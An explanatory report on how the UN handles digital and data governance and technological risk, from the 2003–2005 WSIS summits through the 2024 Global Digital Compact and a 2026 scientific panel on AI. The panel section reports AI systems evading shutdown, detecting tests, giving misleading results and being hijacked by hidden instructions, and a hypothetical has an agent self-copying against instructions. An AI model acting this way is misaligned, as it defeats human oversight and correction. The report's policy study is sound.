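# Digital and data governance at the United Nations: global rules for technology and the risks of rapid technological change

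## How digital technology and data reached the UN agenda

Digital and data governance at the United Nations is the effort by the UN's 193 member states to agree on rules, or at least principles, for digital technologies and the data that people, companies and governments produce with them. It began in the early 2000s with the question of who should manage the Internet and has since widened to online safety, personal data, the market power of large technology companies and artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2024 the member states adopted a Global Digital Compact, and in July 2026 they held the first of a planned series of yearly meetings on AI governance.

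The UN is at the centre of the multilateral system, the institutions and agreements through which states act together. It has no parliament that can pass laws for companies or individuals, so most of what its members agree on digital matters takes effect only if governments then act at home. How much the UN could do about a dangerous technology depends on which of its bodies acts and what kind of document that body adopts.

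### What each part of the UN can do

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. The United Nations Charter allows the Assembly to discuss any question within the Charter's scope, which is broad enough to include software, and to make recommendations to states or the Security Council. States are not legally required to follow these recommendations. The Assembly has stronger powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can set up subsidiary organs, so states can create a panel or a forum by resolution without negotiating a treaty, as they later did with a scientific panel on AI.

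The Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Consensus means only that no state asks for a vote, so a government can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass. But one state can prevent consensus by calling for a vote, even if the other 192 agree. The Assembly seeks consensus because nobody can enforce its recommendations, and states that voted against one are less likely to carry it out. As a result, the wording is presumably loose enough for every government to accept.

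The Security Council has more power than the General Assembly, and far fewer states control it. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under the Charter, all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. Once the Council determines that there is a threat to the peace, it can order an interruption of trade or of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", and if that fails it can use armed force. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. Since the United States and China are home to most of the world's largest technology companies, the Council could hardly bind the industry against the wishes of either government. The United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* explains that when a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly can take up the matter under a 1950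 resolution. Even then, the Assembly can only make recommendations.

Specialised agencies make up a third layer. They are autonomous international organisations with their own leadership and budgets, and they work with the UN under negotiated agreements. The United Nations lists the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as its agency for information and communication technologies. UNESCO deals with education and culture, and the International Civil Aviation Organization develops standards for air transport. An agency can matter more than the Assembly within its own field. The Assembly cannot command an agency, and the Charter lets it do little more than examine the agency's administrative budget and make recommendations about it.

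### Resolutions, declarations and treaties

A resolution is a formal decision of a UN body. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, while Security Council resolutions can be legally binding.

A treaty works differently because it binds only those that consent to it, however many others join. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out four tests. The parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the agreement, and it must be in writing. A document's name normally has no overriding legal effect, so a "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can all be treaties. Adopting a treaty text settles only its wording. A state takes on the obligations by a further act, usually ratification, or accession if it joins later.

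A declaration may or may not be legally binding. States often choose the word to show that they are stating aspirations and do not mean to bind themselves, as with the Rio Declaration on the environment in 1992. But the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, which Britain and China concluded in 1984, is a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 began without binding force, although some of its provisions reflected customary international law (long-standing practices that states have come to accept as obligatory) or later became part of it. A voluntary text can therefore gain legal force over time or be ignored, and readers cannot tell from its form which will happen.

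The 2024 Compact is soft law, a voluntary agreement between states that no court will enforce.

### Digital governance and data governance

Digital governance means the rules, institutions and procedures that guide how people build and use digital technologies. Data governance means the rules on who may collect, hold, share, move and profit from data, and under what safeguards. The terms are similar enough that people often conflate them.

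Social media platforms illustrate the difference between digital governance and data governance. Digital governance concerns what the service does, so it includes government requirements to take down images of child abuse, keep out users below a certain age, or explain how the platform ranks posts. Whether the platform may record a user's location is a question of data governance, as are how long it may keep the record and whether it may send the record to a server abroad or sell it to an advertiser.

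A social media feed falls under both digital and data governance. The company ranks posts using what it knows about each user, so limiting the data changes the feed, and limiting personalised ranking makes some of the data not worth collecting. Elsewhere the two have little to do with each other. A requirement that blind users be able to use the app is hardly about data. A hospital needs rules on who may read its patient records even if it keeps them on paper.

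In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states placed the human rights duties of social media platforms under one objective and data governance under the next.

Multi-stakeholder governance, a term used throughout the UN's work in this field, means rule-making or deliberation in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. It came into UN digital policy through the Internet, which private companies and engineers largely ran before diplomats took an interest.

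### The World Summit and the Internet, 2003–2005

The General Assembly endorsed a World Summit on the Information Society in December 2001. According to the summit's *About WSIS*, it took place in two phases, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The ITU counted 11,000 participants at the first and more than 19,000 at the second.

Much of the World Summit on the Information Society was about development. Its *Declaration of Principles* (2003) committed delegates to closing the digital divide, the gap between people and countries that benefit from information technology and those that do not. Internet management was a more delicate subject. The delegates agreed that it should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with governments, business and civil society all fully involved, but also that authority over public policy for the Internet is the sovereign right of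 states. These principles are in tension, and the delegates asked the Secretary-General to set up a working group to address the problem.

The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) adopted a working definition of Internet governance as the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that governments, the private sector and civil society develop "in their respective roles" to shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it. The phrase "in their respective roles" let everyone sign because it doesn't specify what the roles are. States used the phrase again in the Global Digital Compact in 2024.

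Delegates at Tunis also asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum, open to all stakeholders, where participants could discuss policy, exchange good practice and raise emerging issues. They deliberately kept the Forum weak by making it non-binding, giving it no oversight function, and specifying that it would not replace any existing body or take part in the Internet's day-to-day running. In the same document, they conceded that many international policy issues were "not adequately addressed by the current mechanisms". States had therefore already put the complaint about missing institutions in writing in 2005, but responded only by creating a forum for discussion.

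Data barely figured as a subject of its own. The Tunis text has a paragraph calling on everyone to protect privacy and personal data. Data became prominent later as a resource whose movement across borders might need common rules and whose profits countries might share.

### *Our Common Agenda*, 2021

The next push came from a general worry about the UN. On its 75th anniversary in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, member states pledged to strengthen international cooperation and asked Secretary-General António Guterres for proposals. His September 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, proposed a Summit of the Future and promised a high-level board, led by former heads of state and government, to identify where global governance most needed improving.

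Guterres also called for a Global Digital Compact, drawing on earlier work by a UN panel on digital cooperation. The ITU's *Digital cooperation is key to Our Common Agenda* describes the proposed compact as an understanding between member states, the private sector and civil society. States eventually accepted much less than that. In the adopted text, they speak "as governments" and promise to work in partnership with everyone else.

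### The Advisory Board

Guterres appointed the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Advisory Board) in 2022, according to UN Geneva's *UN advisory board charts fresh path to better global governance*. Its task was to advise member states before the Summit, and its advice was not binding.

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired it. The other ten members were:

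- Xu Bu, a Chinese diplomat and president of the China Institute of International Studies
- Jayati Ghosh, an Indian economist
- Poonam Ghimire, a Nepali climate activist
- Donald Kaberuka, a former finance minister of Rwanda and president of the African Development Bank
- Azza Karam, an Egyptian professor and secretary-general of Religions for Peace
- Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology and politics
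- Tharman Shanmugaratnam, a senior minister in Singapore
- Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar and former State Department official
- Ilona Szabó de Carvalho, founder of the Igarapé Institute in Brazil
- Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia

The board's experience was mainly in politics and development. Nyabola was the only member whose work centred on digital technology, and no computer scientist or technology executive had a seat. The members consulted hundreds of people over a year. The United Nations University's *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023) records that the university's Centre for Policy Research supplied the research and drafted the report, working closely with the Secretary-General's office. The advice was formally independent, but people inside the UN system wrote much of it.

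The report appeared in April 2023. In the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism's *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the members proposed six "transformative shifts":

1. Rebuild trust in multilateralism through inclusion and accountability.
2. Regain balance with nature and provide clean energy for all.
3. Ensure sustainable finance.
4. Support a just digital transition that makes use of data and protects against digital harms.
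5. Build fair and effective arrangements for collective security.
6. Strengthen governance for current and emerging transnational risks.

### What Shift Four diagnosed

The Advisory Board began its chapter on digital and data governance, *Shift Four* (2023), by acknowledging that cooperation has been slow because the subject is complex and politically sensitive. It then described three failures.

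Governments and regional blocs had each legislated alone, leaving a patchwork of rules. The members expected this to hold back innovation and jobs, and to hurt low-income countries and poorer people most. They wanted "convergence over uniformity", which would allow national differences as long as the systems could work together.

The members also found that "no single forum is responsible for agenda-setting and coordination", although they called the landscape "already cluttered" and named the ITU, the UN's development programme, its trade and development body and its human rights office among those working in it. Civil society groups could agree on an agenda for digital rights in some of these forums but had no authority to carry it out. No one produced a regular, trusted assessment of digital harms, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. As a remedy, the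 Board proposed a global commission to focus the existing efforts.

Speed was another problem. Large companies had often introduced new technologies faster than countries could build the institutions to regulate them, and the members wrote that the "multilateral system trails even further behind." If that is right, the UN is poorly placed to lead on rules, and it might do better to connect what regulators are already doing than to draft a global code.

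The Board cited a forecast that data flows would triple by 2026. It observed that no coherent system existed to govern these flows either, so it proposed a set of common principles.

The diagnosis is plausible, and delegates at the 2005 summit had said something similar, but the chapter offers little evidence for it. The members gave no detailed example of a company caught between two countries' laws or of a poor country harmed by the patchwork, and they did not measure how far behind the UN had fallen. The diagnosis is best read as the considered judgement of experienced politicians and officials.

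### Where the existential risks went

In the opening pages of the report, the Advisory Board called on states to make good use of digital technology and to guard against "the existential risks posed by rapidly accelerating technological evolution". "Existential risk" usually means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects. The Board did not define the phrase or say there which technologies it meant.

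Shift Four deals with poverty, inequality, rights, cyberattacks, disinformation and data, but its text does not mention AI. The members put AI in Shift Six, among emerging transnational risks, alongside climate change, pandemics, biological weapons and organised crime. They wrote there that the unregulated growth of transformative AI poses "massive – even existential – risks". Johnson-Sirleaf and Löfven (2023) had already made this split in *Six Transformational Shifts in Global Governance*, a statement they issued two months before the report, which listed AI with pandemics and other risks, and the digital transition separately.

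There is a case for the arrangement, since disputes over where companies store customer records have little in common with weapons that select their own targets. But both involve the same companies, computers and data, and the Board itself wanted its proposed digital commission to host the talks on AI.

### The Summit of the Future, 2024

A month after the Board reported, Guterres set out detailed ideas for the digital agreement in *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), a United Nations policy brief for governments. Governments then negotiated the agreement, and in September 2024 the Summit of the Future adopted the Pact for the Future, with the Compact as its first annex. In the Compact, governments reaffirmed the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, including the Internet Governance Forum, which they called the primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance.

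The negotiators divided the subjects differently from the Board. In the Compact, AI is the last of five objectives, directly after data governance. They also limited the Compact to "the non-military domain", which excluded autonomous weapons and AI-controlled nuclear launches. The Board had covered both alongside civilian AI in Shift Six.

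## Which technological dangers the UN treats as global concerns

The Advisory Board and the governments that negotiated the Compact listed the dangers of technology under different headings and used different terms for them. "Existential risk" has a fairly exact meaning in philosophy, but UN members have not agreed on a definition of "digital harm". The difference matters because governments can repair some kinds of damage afterwards but not others.

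### The vocabulary of danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 and refined it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Besides extinction, his definition covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. It would include a war that left a few million survivors who could never rebuild, or a dictatorship that used surveillance technology to stay in power forever. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population but was not an existential disaster by this definition, because Europe recovered.

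Bostrom concluded that safeguards against an existential disaster have to work the first time. Governments usually learn to manage a danger by experiencing it, as when they tighten aviation rules after a crash, but nobody can learn from an existential disaster that way.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, which humanity might survive and recover from. COVID-19 qualifies by the standard suggested in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. The book leaves the boundary vague, but suggests that an event that killed ten million people or cost ten trillion dollars would qualify, and one that killed ten thousand would not.

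In the Pact for the Future, governments used the UN term "complex global shock" for an event that severely disrupts a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population, with effects across several sectors at once. They added that an armed conflict does not by itself count as one. The term belongs to emergency planning, and an event can qualify with few deaths and no permanent damage if it disrupts enough sectors in enough countries.

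The Advisory Board used "digital harm" throughout Shift Four without defining it, and left "the definition and measurement of global digital harms" to the commission it wanted states to create. In ordinary use the phrase covers anything bad, however small, that people suffer through digital technology or through losing access to it. It applies when a stranger blackmails a teenager with a faked photograph and when hackers switch off a country's power grid.

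These terms overlap because they measure different things. "Existential" is about permanence and "digital" is about the cause, so one event could be both.

### Where the word "existential" appears

UN documents that discussed the end of humanity long focused mainly on nuclear war. *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, reports that a search of the UN's digital library found fewer than a hundred mentions of existential risks in a very large collection. More than two-thirds concerned nuclear war, while AI and engineered organisms hardly came up. A word search can miss relevant work, since diplomats can negotiate about biological weapons for decades without writing "extinction". But the results do show that the UN did not usually treat such risks as a single category.

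In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres wrote that the UN should try to define and identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and that governments should not wait for agreed definitions before acting. He also proposed a regular report on global risks.

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism used the word "existential" more freely. It applied the word to accelerating technology and to AI, called nuclear weapons "the most immediate existential risk to life on this planet", and suggested a fund for research on the existential risks of ungoverned AI. Nuclear weapons may well qualify in Bostrom's sense, although researchers disagree about whether any survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild. "Technological evolution" is too vague to judge by his definition.

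The members used milder terms for other dangers, including some that were no less serious. They warned that the capacity to develop biological weapons is accelerating and spreading. They wanted common standards for handling hazardous biological materials and a standing scientific review under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. They did not call any of this existential, although an engineered pathogen is a standard example in the literature on extinction. They discussed autonomous weapons in terms of humanitarian law and human control. Even their proposed ban on nuclear launches without human control is based on human responsibility for the use of force.

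The harms in Shift Four are state-sponsored disinformation, interference with another country's digital infrastructure, open-ended internet shutdowns, cyberattacks and the exploitation of the online world by hostile groups. Shift Four does not use the word "existential", but the members thought these harms serious enough to count as threats to peace and security, and asked states to consider letting the International Criminal Court and the International Court of Justice act on them.

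Governments were more careful in their own text. They warned of rising "catastrophic and existential risks", many of them the result of human choices, in the opening paragraphs of the Pact for the Future, but did not list them. Further on, they promised to press ahead with talks on autonomous weapons and to address the risks of military AI. The nearest equivalent in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is a sentence about "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known". In the next sentence, governments recognise a need to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology.

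The Compact refers to risks "some of which are not yet fully known", wording that governments worried about runaway AI can read as including it, without requiring governments that consider it science fiction to agree. The Compact's specific promises concern familiar matters: Internet access, digital skills, human rights online, and the abuse of children.

So the Board's members, who could only advise, applied the strongest word to a particular technology, while governments used it only in general terms. Governments may have avoided naming a technology because doing so raises the question of whose companies are creating the danger. Or most delegations may care more about the billions of people without a decent Internet connection. The texts are consistent with either explanation.

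### The Global Risk Report

The risk report that Guterres had proposed came out in July 2025, according to *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, an article from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The *UN Global Risk Report* (United Nations, 2024) is dated by the year of its data. In it, the UN acknowledged that it had no official definition of a global risk and, for the report, defined one as an event or condition that would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet. This bar is lower than Bostrom's, and lower than catastrophe, so a long recession would meet it.

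Officials collected over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports, then cut the list to 28 with help from a forecasting centre at the University of Denver and from UN agencies. Between February and May 2024, they ran an online survey asking respondents to rate, on scales from 1 to 7, how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the impact would be. The report's "importance" score combines the two ratings (judging by the numbers, analysts probably multiplied them, which would make 49 the maximum).

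Each respondent also received five of the 28 risks at random and rated, again from 1 to 7, how well multilateral institutions could identify each one in advance, reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. The preparedness score is the average of these ratings.

The table gives the results for the risks most closely connected with technology.

| Risk | Rank among 28 | Importance | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
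| Mis- and disinformation | 3 | 35.4 | 4.0 |
| Biorisks | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 14 | 31.7 | 3.9 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 19 | 30.8 | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 26 | 27.5 | 4.1 |

Inaction on climate change ranked first, with a score of 37.2 for importance and the highest preparedness score, 4.8. The analysts identified eleven "global vulnerabilities", risks that respondents considered both important and poorly prepared for. Disinformation stood out most. Cybersecurity, AI and the concentration of power formed a technological group. The other vulnerabilities included biorisks and a new pandemic, but not weapons of mass destruction.

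Asked when each risk would do serious harm, 84% of respondents said disinformation was already doing so. For AI, 42% expected serious harm in the next one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. AI ranked among the top ten risks in North Africa and Western Asia and in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, but not in Europe and North America, Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa.

The survey is limited as evidence because it measured opinion, as its designers acknowledged, and because the UN chose whom to ask. In the questionnaire, the United Nations (2024) told respondents that it had identified them through academic and professional networks, and that they needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. The analysts kept 1,111 of 1,786 responses, having discarded 511 mainly because they were too incomplete and 144 for lack of consent. People in Europe and Northern America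 supplied 46% of the responses kept. Respondents were judging the readiness of institutions like the UN, and slightly more responses came from UN staff (86) than from official representatives of member states (83).

The differences are small too. A new pandemic, in twelfth place, is 1.1 points from AI in seventeenth, and the analysts published the ranking without margins of error. Each person judged preparedness for only five risks, so each preparedness score is based on about 200 people at most. These scores all lie between 3.6 and 4.8, close to the middle of the scale. Guterres wrote in the preface that "we remain dangerously unprepared", which is a stronger judgment than the respondents gave.

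The main problem with using the survey to assess existential risk, though, is what it asked about. Its definition of AI risk covers adverse effects of progress in AI and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, but not loss of control. A respondent who ranked AI low might have thought that machines will never escape human control, or might not have considered the possibility. The severity scale also can't distinguish extinction from a very bad decade, since both would get a 7.

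The answers also date from early 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* uses a later survey of over 1,300 experts, conducted in August and September 2025. In that survey, adverse outcomes of AI rose further in rank between the short term and the ten-year horizon than any of the other 32 risks. These results are also opinions, and the respondents were chosen differently. The UN has promised a second edition of its own report by the end of 2026.

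### What the Scientific Panel found in 2026

The UN now has another source of evidence about the dangers in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed to assess civilian AI. The panel wrote in its *Preliminary Report*, published in July, that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its findings do not include the words "existential" or "extinction".

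The co-chairs spoke more strongly at the launch. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. The journalist Maria Ressa spoke of risks "to our species". Bengio's claim that there is no guarantee is easier to defend than a prediction of catastrophe. The panel did not estimate the probability of catastrophe.

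There are documented cases of criminals using AI systems to help them break into computers, but most of the panel's evidence on cyberattacks concerns what the systems can do. In the spring of 2026 an advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Models of this kind also raised the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. On a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. Defenders made most of these discoveries and used them for repairs, but attackers can use the same skill. AI agents are also easy to hijack. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

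Outsiders can check little of this themselves. The panel found that the companies being evaluated largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive results developers choose to share. A government that wants to know how well a new model could attack its power grid therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of the company that built it.

The panel knew less about biological misuse than about any other danger. It reported that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy an engineered pathogen, but it documented no attack. It said science cannot yet answer with confidence how large the risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. The panel's mandate also excluded biological weapons in the military domain, so the UN's scientific assessment does not cover programmes that governments might run.

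The evidence on loss of control comes mainly from laboratories, where AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and some can produce misleading results, so passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. The panel added that agents have already disobeyed instructions and that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These findings fall short of a catastrophe, which would require a system to act against its operators in the real world, avoid correction for long enough to do large-scale damage, and have the means to do it. The panel presented evidence that some of the conditions for this exist, and argued that capabilities are growing faster than the methods for checking them.

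With information, harm is already visible, although its size is in dispute. Researchers counted 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. In one case callers with a cloned voice of a sitting head of state told voters to stay away from a primary election. The panel described three wider effects:

- Epistemic erosion, in which people gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood together.
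- The liar's dividend, where a guilty politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.
- Synthetic consensus, meaning masses of AI-written comments that give the impression of public agreement.

In experiments, a model optimised for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points, and false claims were as persuasive as true ones.

The panel was inconsistent about how AI has affected elections. In one chapter it wrote of documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes. In another it noted that experts disagree about AI's role in recent cases, including the Romanian presidential election that the country's Constitutional Court annulled. The panel's list of evidence gaps supports the more cautious view, because it says researchers still poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on a whole society.

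The concentration of AI is the best measured of these dangers. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. At several points in the supply chain for advanced chips, one company has 80% or more of the world market. The consequences are much less certain. The panel warned that concentration could enable authoritarian capture and weaken democratic accountability, and it could point to AI surveillance already in use. But it did not estimate how likely concentration is to lead to authoritarian rule.

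UN News' *‘The science is here’* quotes Guterres as saying at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know". That is fair for the documented harms, but the panel's message on catastrophic harms was closer to saying that nobody knows yet and that waiting to find out could be dangerous. The next annual report is to inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

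### Four cases

Whether an engineered pandemic would be existential depends on its severity. If a terrorist group released a modified virus that killed twenty million people, it would be a global catastrophe and a global shock. It would be existential only if so few people survived, or in such a state, that civilisation could never recover. The same laboratory accident or attack could end in any of these ways, depending on how the pathogen spreads and how soon someone detects it. In the Global Risk Report, "biorisks" covers outbreaks of natural, accidental and deliberate origin. This makes sense for hospitals, which treat patients in the same way whatever the source. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response welcomed the report on similar grounds in *UN Global Risk Report Highlights Pandemic and Biorisk Vulnerabilities*, since natural and man-made outbreaks can both lead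 to economic crises and political tension. Grouping them makes less sense for prevention, because bird markets and DNA synthesis companies need different rules.

An AI system that escapes control might be just a nuisance. If an agent copied itself to rented servers against instructions, and engineers found and deleted the copies within days, that would be a digital harm at most. If the system could keep humans from ever correcting it, the event would be existential in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died, because people would have lost the power to decide their own future. The category of global shock fits this case badly, because UN procedures for shocks are meant to organise a response after something has gone wrong, and by then nobody might be able to carry it out. Of the UN texts, Shift Six and the panel's report come closest to addressing the problem. The Compact makes a general commitment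 to human oversight.

A long internet shutdown is clearly a digital harm and, in most cases, nothing larger. When a government cuts off its population during an election or a protest, hospitals, businesses and families inside the country suffer, but the rest of the world carries on. No plausible version threatens extinction. Yet this is the danger for which the UN has the plainest text: in the Compact, governments committed themselves to "refrain from Internet shutdowns". They could write so clearly because a shutdown is a deliberate act by a known party, usually one of themselves. For the same reason the promise is easy to break, as the government that ought to protect the public is the one doing the damage. (A worldwide failure of networks would be a different matter. The Global Risk Report includes a scenario in which billions of people lose digital services at once, and that would be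 a global shock.)

Mass disinformation ranks above every other technology-related danger in the UN survey, but it may never produce a single event that anyone could call a shock or a catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls dangers like this existential risk factors, because they make an existential disaster more likely without being one themselves. In one fictional scenario in the Global Risk Report, a convincing series of fake videos shows a country preparing for war against an ally. Trust between governments collapses, and they later fail to cooperate on pandemics and cyberattacks. The scenario is not meant as a forecast, but if disinformation works anything like this, a UN programme against it also reduces larger risks, by an amount that nobody can currently measure.

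The terms are therefore better for classifying outcomes than technologies. When officials call AI or biotechnology "existential", they are referring to the worst thing it might do, and they still need to explain how that could happen.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics think that officials should not use the word at all. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that attention is limited and that fear of a hypothetical superintelligence draws it away from people whom AI is already hurting. The editorial also argues that this fear helps AI companies by making their products sound more powerful.

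The Scientific Panel cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in eleven countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also linked several deaths to chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users. These harms fall mostly on women, children and people who are already disadvantaged. It would be a poor result if diplomats spent the Global Dialogue on hypothetical scenarios and gave these victims little attention.

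Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about catastrophic risks from AI and others headlines about its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants more in every group. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about the UN, where negotiating time and money are scarce and a delegation of three people may have to choose between meetings held at the same time.

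In the UN's own documents, however, extreme risks seem to have received less space than other concerns, rather than crowding them out. Governments devoted the first objectives of the Compact to access, the digital economy and rights, and gave unknown "risks for humanity" a sentence or two. The Scientific Panel wrote far more pages on languages, jobs, schools and children than on loss of control.

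Some of the remedies are also the same. Independent tests before release can reveal whether a model encourages suicidal users and whether it helps people make pathogens. A requirement to report serious incidents would cover both kinds of harm. The two agendas do compete for resources such as research funding. A fund for existential risks from AI, like the one the Advisory Board suggested, would not help a teenager harmed by deepfakes this year. Governments would have to decide how much of the budget each agenda deserves, and a panel that has not estimated the probability of catastrophe cannot advise them on how to divide it.

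## The case for global rules when technology moves faster than law

A government that waits for someone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe may wait a long time. The case for acting sooner, and for acting together, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the harms that technology causes cross borders.
2. Competition between companies and between states weakens safeguards that only one of them adopts.
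3. Technology changes faster than governments make rules.
4. Governments therefore need shared rules before anyone has proved the harm.

The Advisory Board and the Scientific Panel each made parts of this argument, though neither set it out in this form. Competition is the best reason for shared rules. Cross-border harm and speed mostly show that governments need shared information. A reader could accept all three premises and still doubt that the UN should write the rules.

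### Harms that cross borders

The risks from some technologies plainly cross borders. Pathogens and computer viruses spread between countries, and so can open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model has almost no way to prevent others from retraining it for malicious purposes, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. If one country banned the model, its citizens would still be exposed to criminals using it abroad.

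But many harms are local and depend on local institutions. The panel cited a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The comparison is loose, because the American figure covers only young people in certain jobs, but it suggests that labour law and training matter. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but worse in a later test. A version that gave guided hints reduced the damage, and an education ministry can require that version without any other country's agreement.

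Common rules make sense where a country cannot protect its own people by regulating its own territory, as when a foreign company is about to release a dangerous model. Supporters of global rules usually argue for them even where the harm is local, because the product may be foreign. Most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and their citizens use systems that nobody in the country can inspect. That is a good reason for countries to share test results and incident reports, but hardly a reason for Denmark and Kenya to have the same rules for schools.

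### When competition weakens safeguards

Suppose states A and B each host a company building advanced AI, and each government decides whether to require thorough safety tests, which take time, before release. The invented numbers in this table rank the outcomes for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

| | B requires tests | B drops tests |
|---|---|---|
| A requires tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
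| A drops tests | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B requires tests, A does better by dropping them, because its company reaches the market first (4 instead of 3). If B drops them, A still does better by dropping them, because otherwise its company falls behind while its people face B's untested systems anyway (2 instead of 1). B has the same incentives. In this prisoner's dilemma, both governments drop the tests and end up with 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping them.

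Now suppose that foreign buyers avoid an untested system when a tested one is on sale, so that a state that drops its tests alone gets 2 instead of 4. Each state's best choice is then to do whatever the other does, so neither gains by starting or stopping tests alone. In this coordination problem, neither government has a reason to cheat, but each may still drop its tests if it suspects that the other is about to.

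In a coordination problem, a public standard and some evidence that the other side is following it may be enough to secure cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise does little unless somebody checks that it is kept and breaking it has consequences.

States also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each promise to require tests until the other cheats, and then to drop them for good. A state that cheats gains one point once (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is above one half. But this works only if the other state can see the cheating and there are later rounds. A government that believes the first country to build a very powerful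 AI will stay ahead forever has little reason to consider later rounds.

Nobody knows which table describes the real world. The panel warned that pure competition between companies and countries could cause a "race to the bottom", but it also reported that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds, so a company can sometimes hold back while its rivals compete. Since the companies set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them, this is weak evidence of what they would do if a rival were about to overtake them. If the prisoner's dilemma is even a fair approximation, national safeguards will tend to erode, which is the strongest reason for several states to share rules.

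### How fast AI is improving

The long-standing gap between technology and law is known as the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018), a blog post, lists government's declining ability to adapt as one of the causes. With AI, researchers can at least measure how fast the technology is changing.

The panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. This kind of measurement comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which times professional software engineers on a set of tasks, or has experts estimate the time, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that it completes with 50% probability (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026,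 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with a wide margin of error (170 to 729 minutes).

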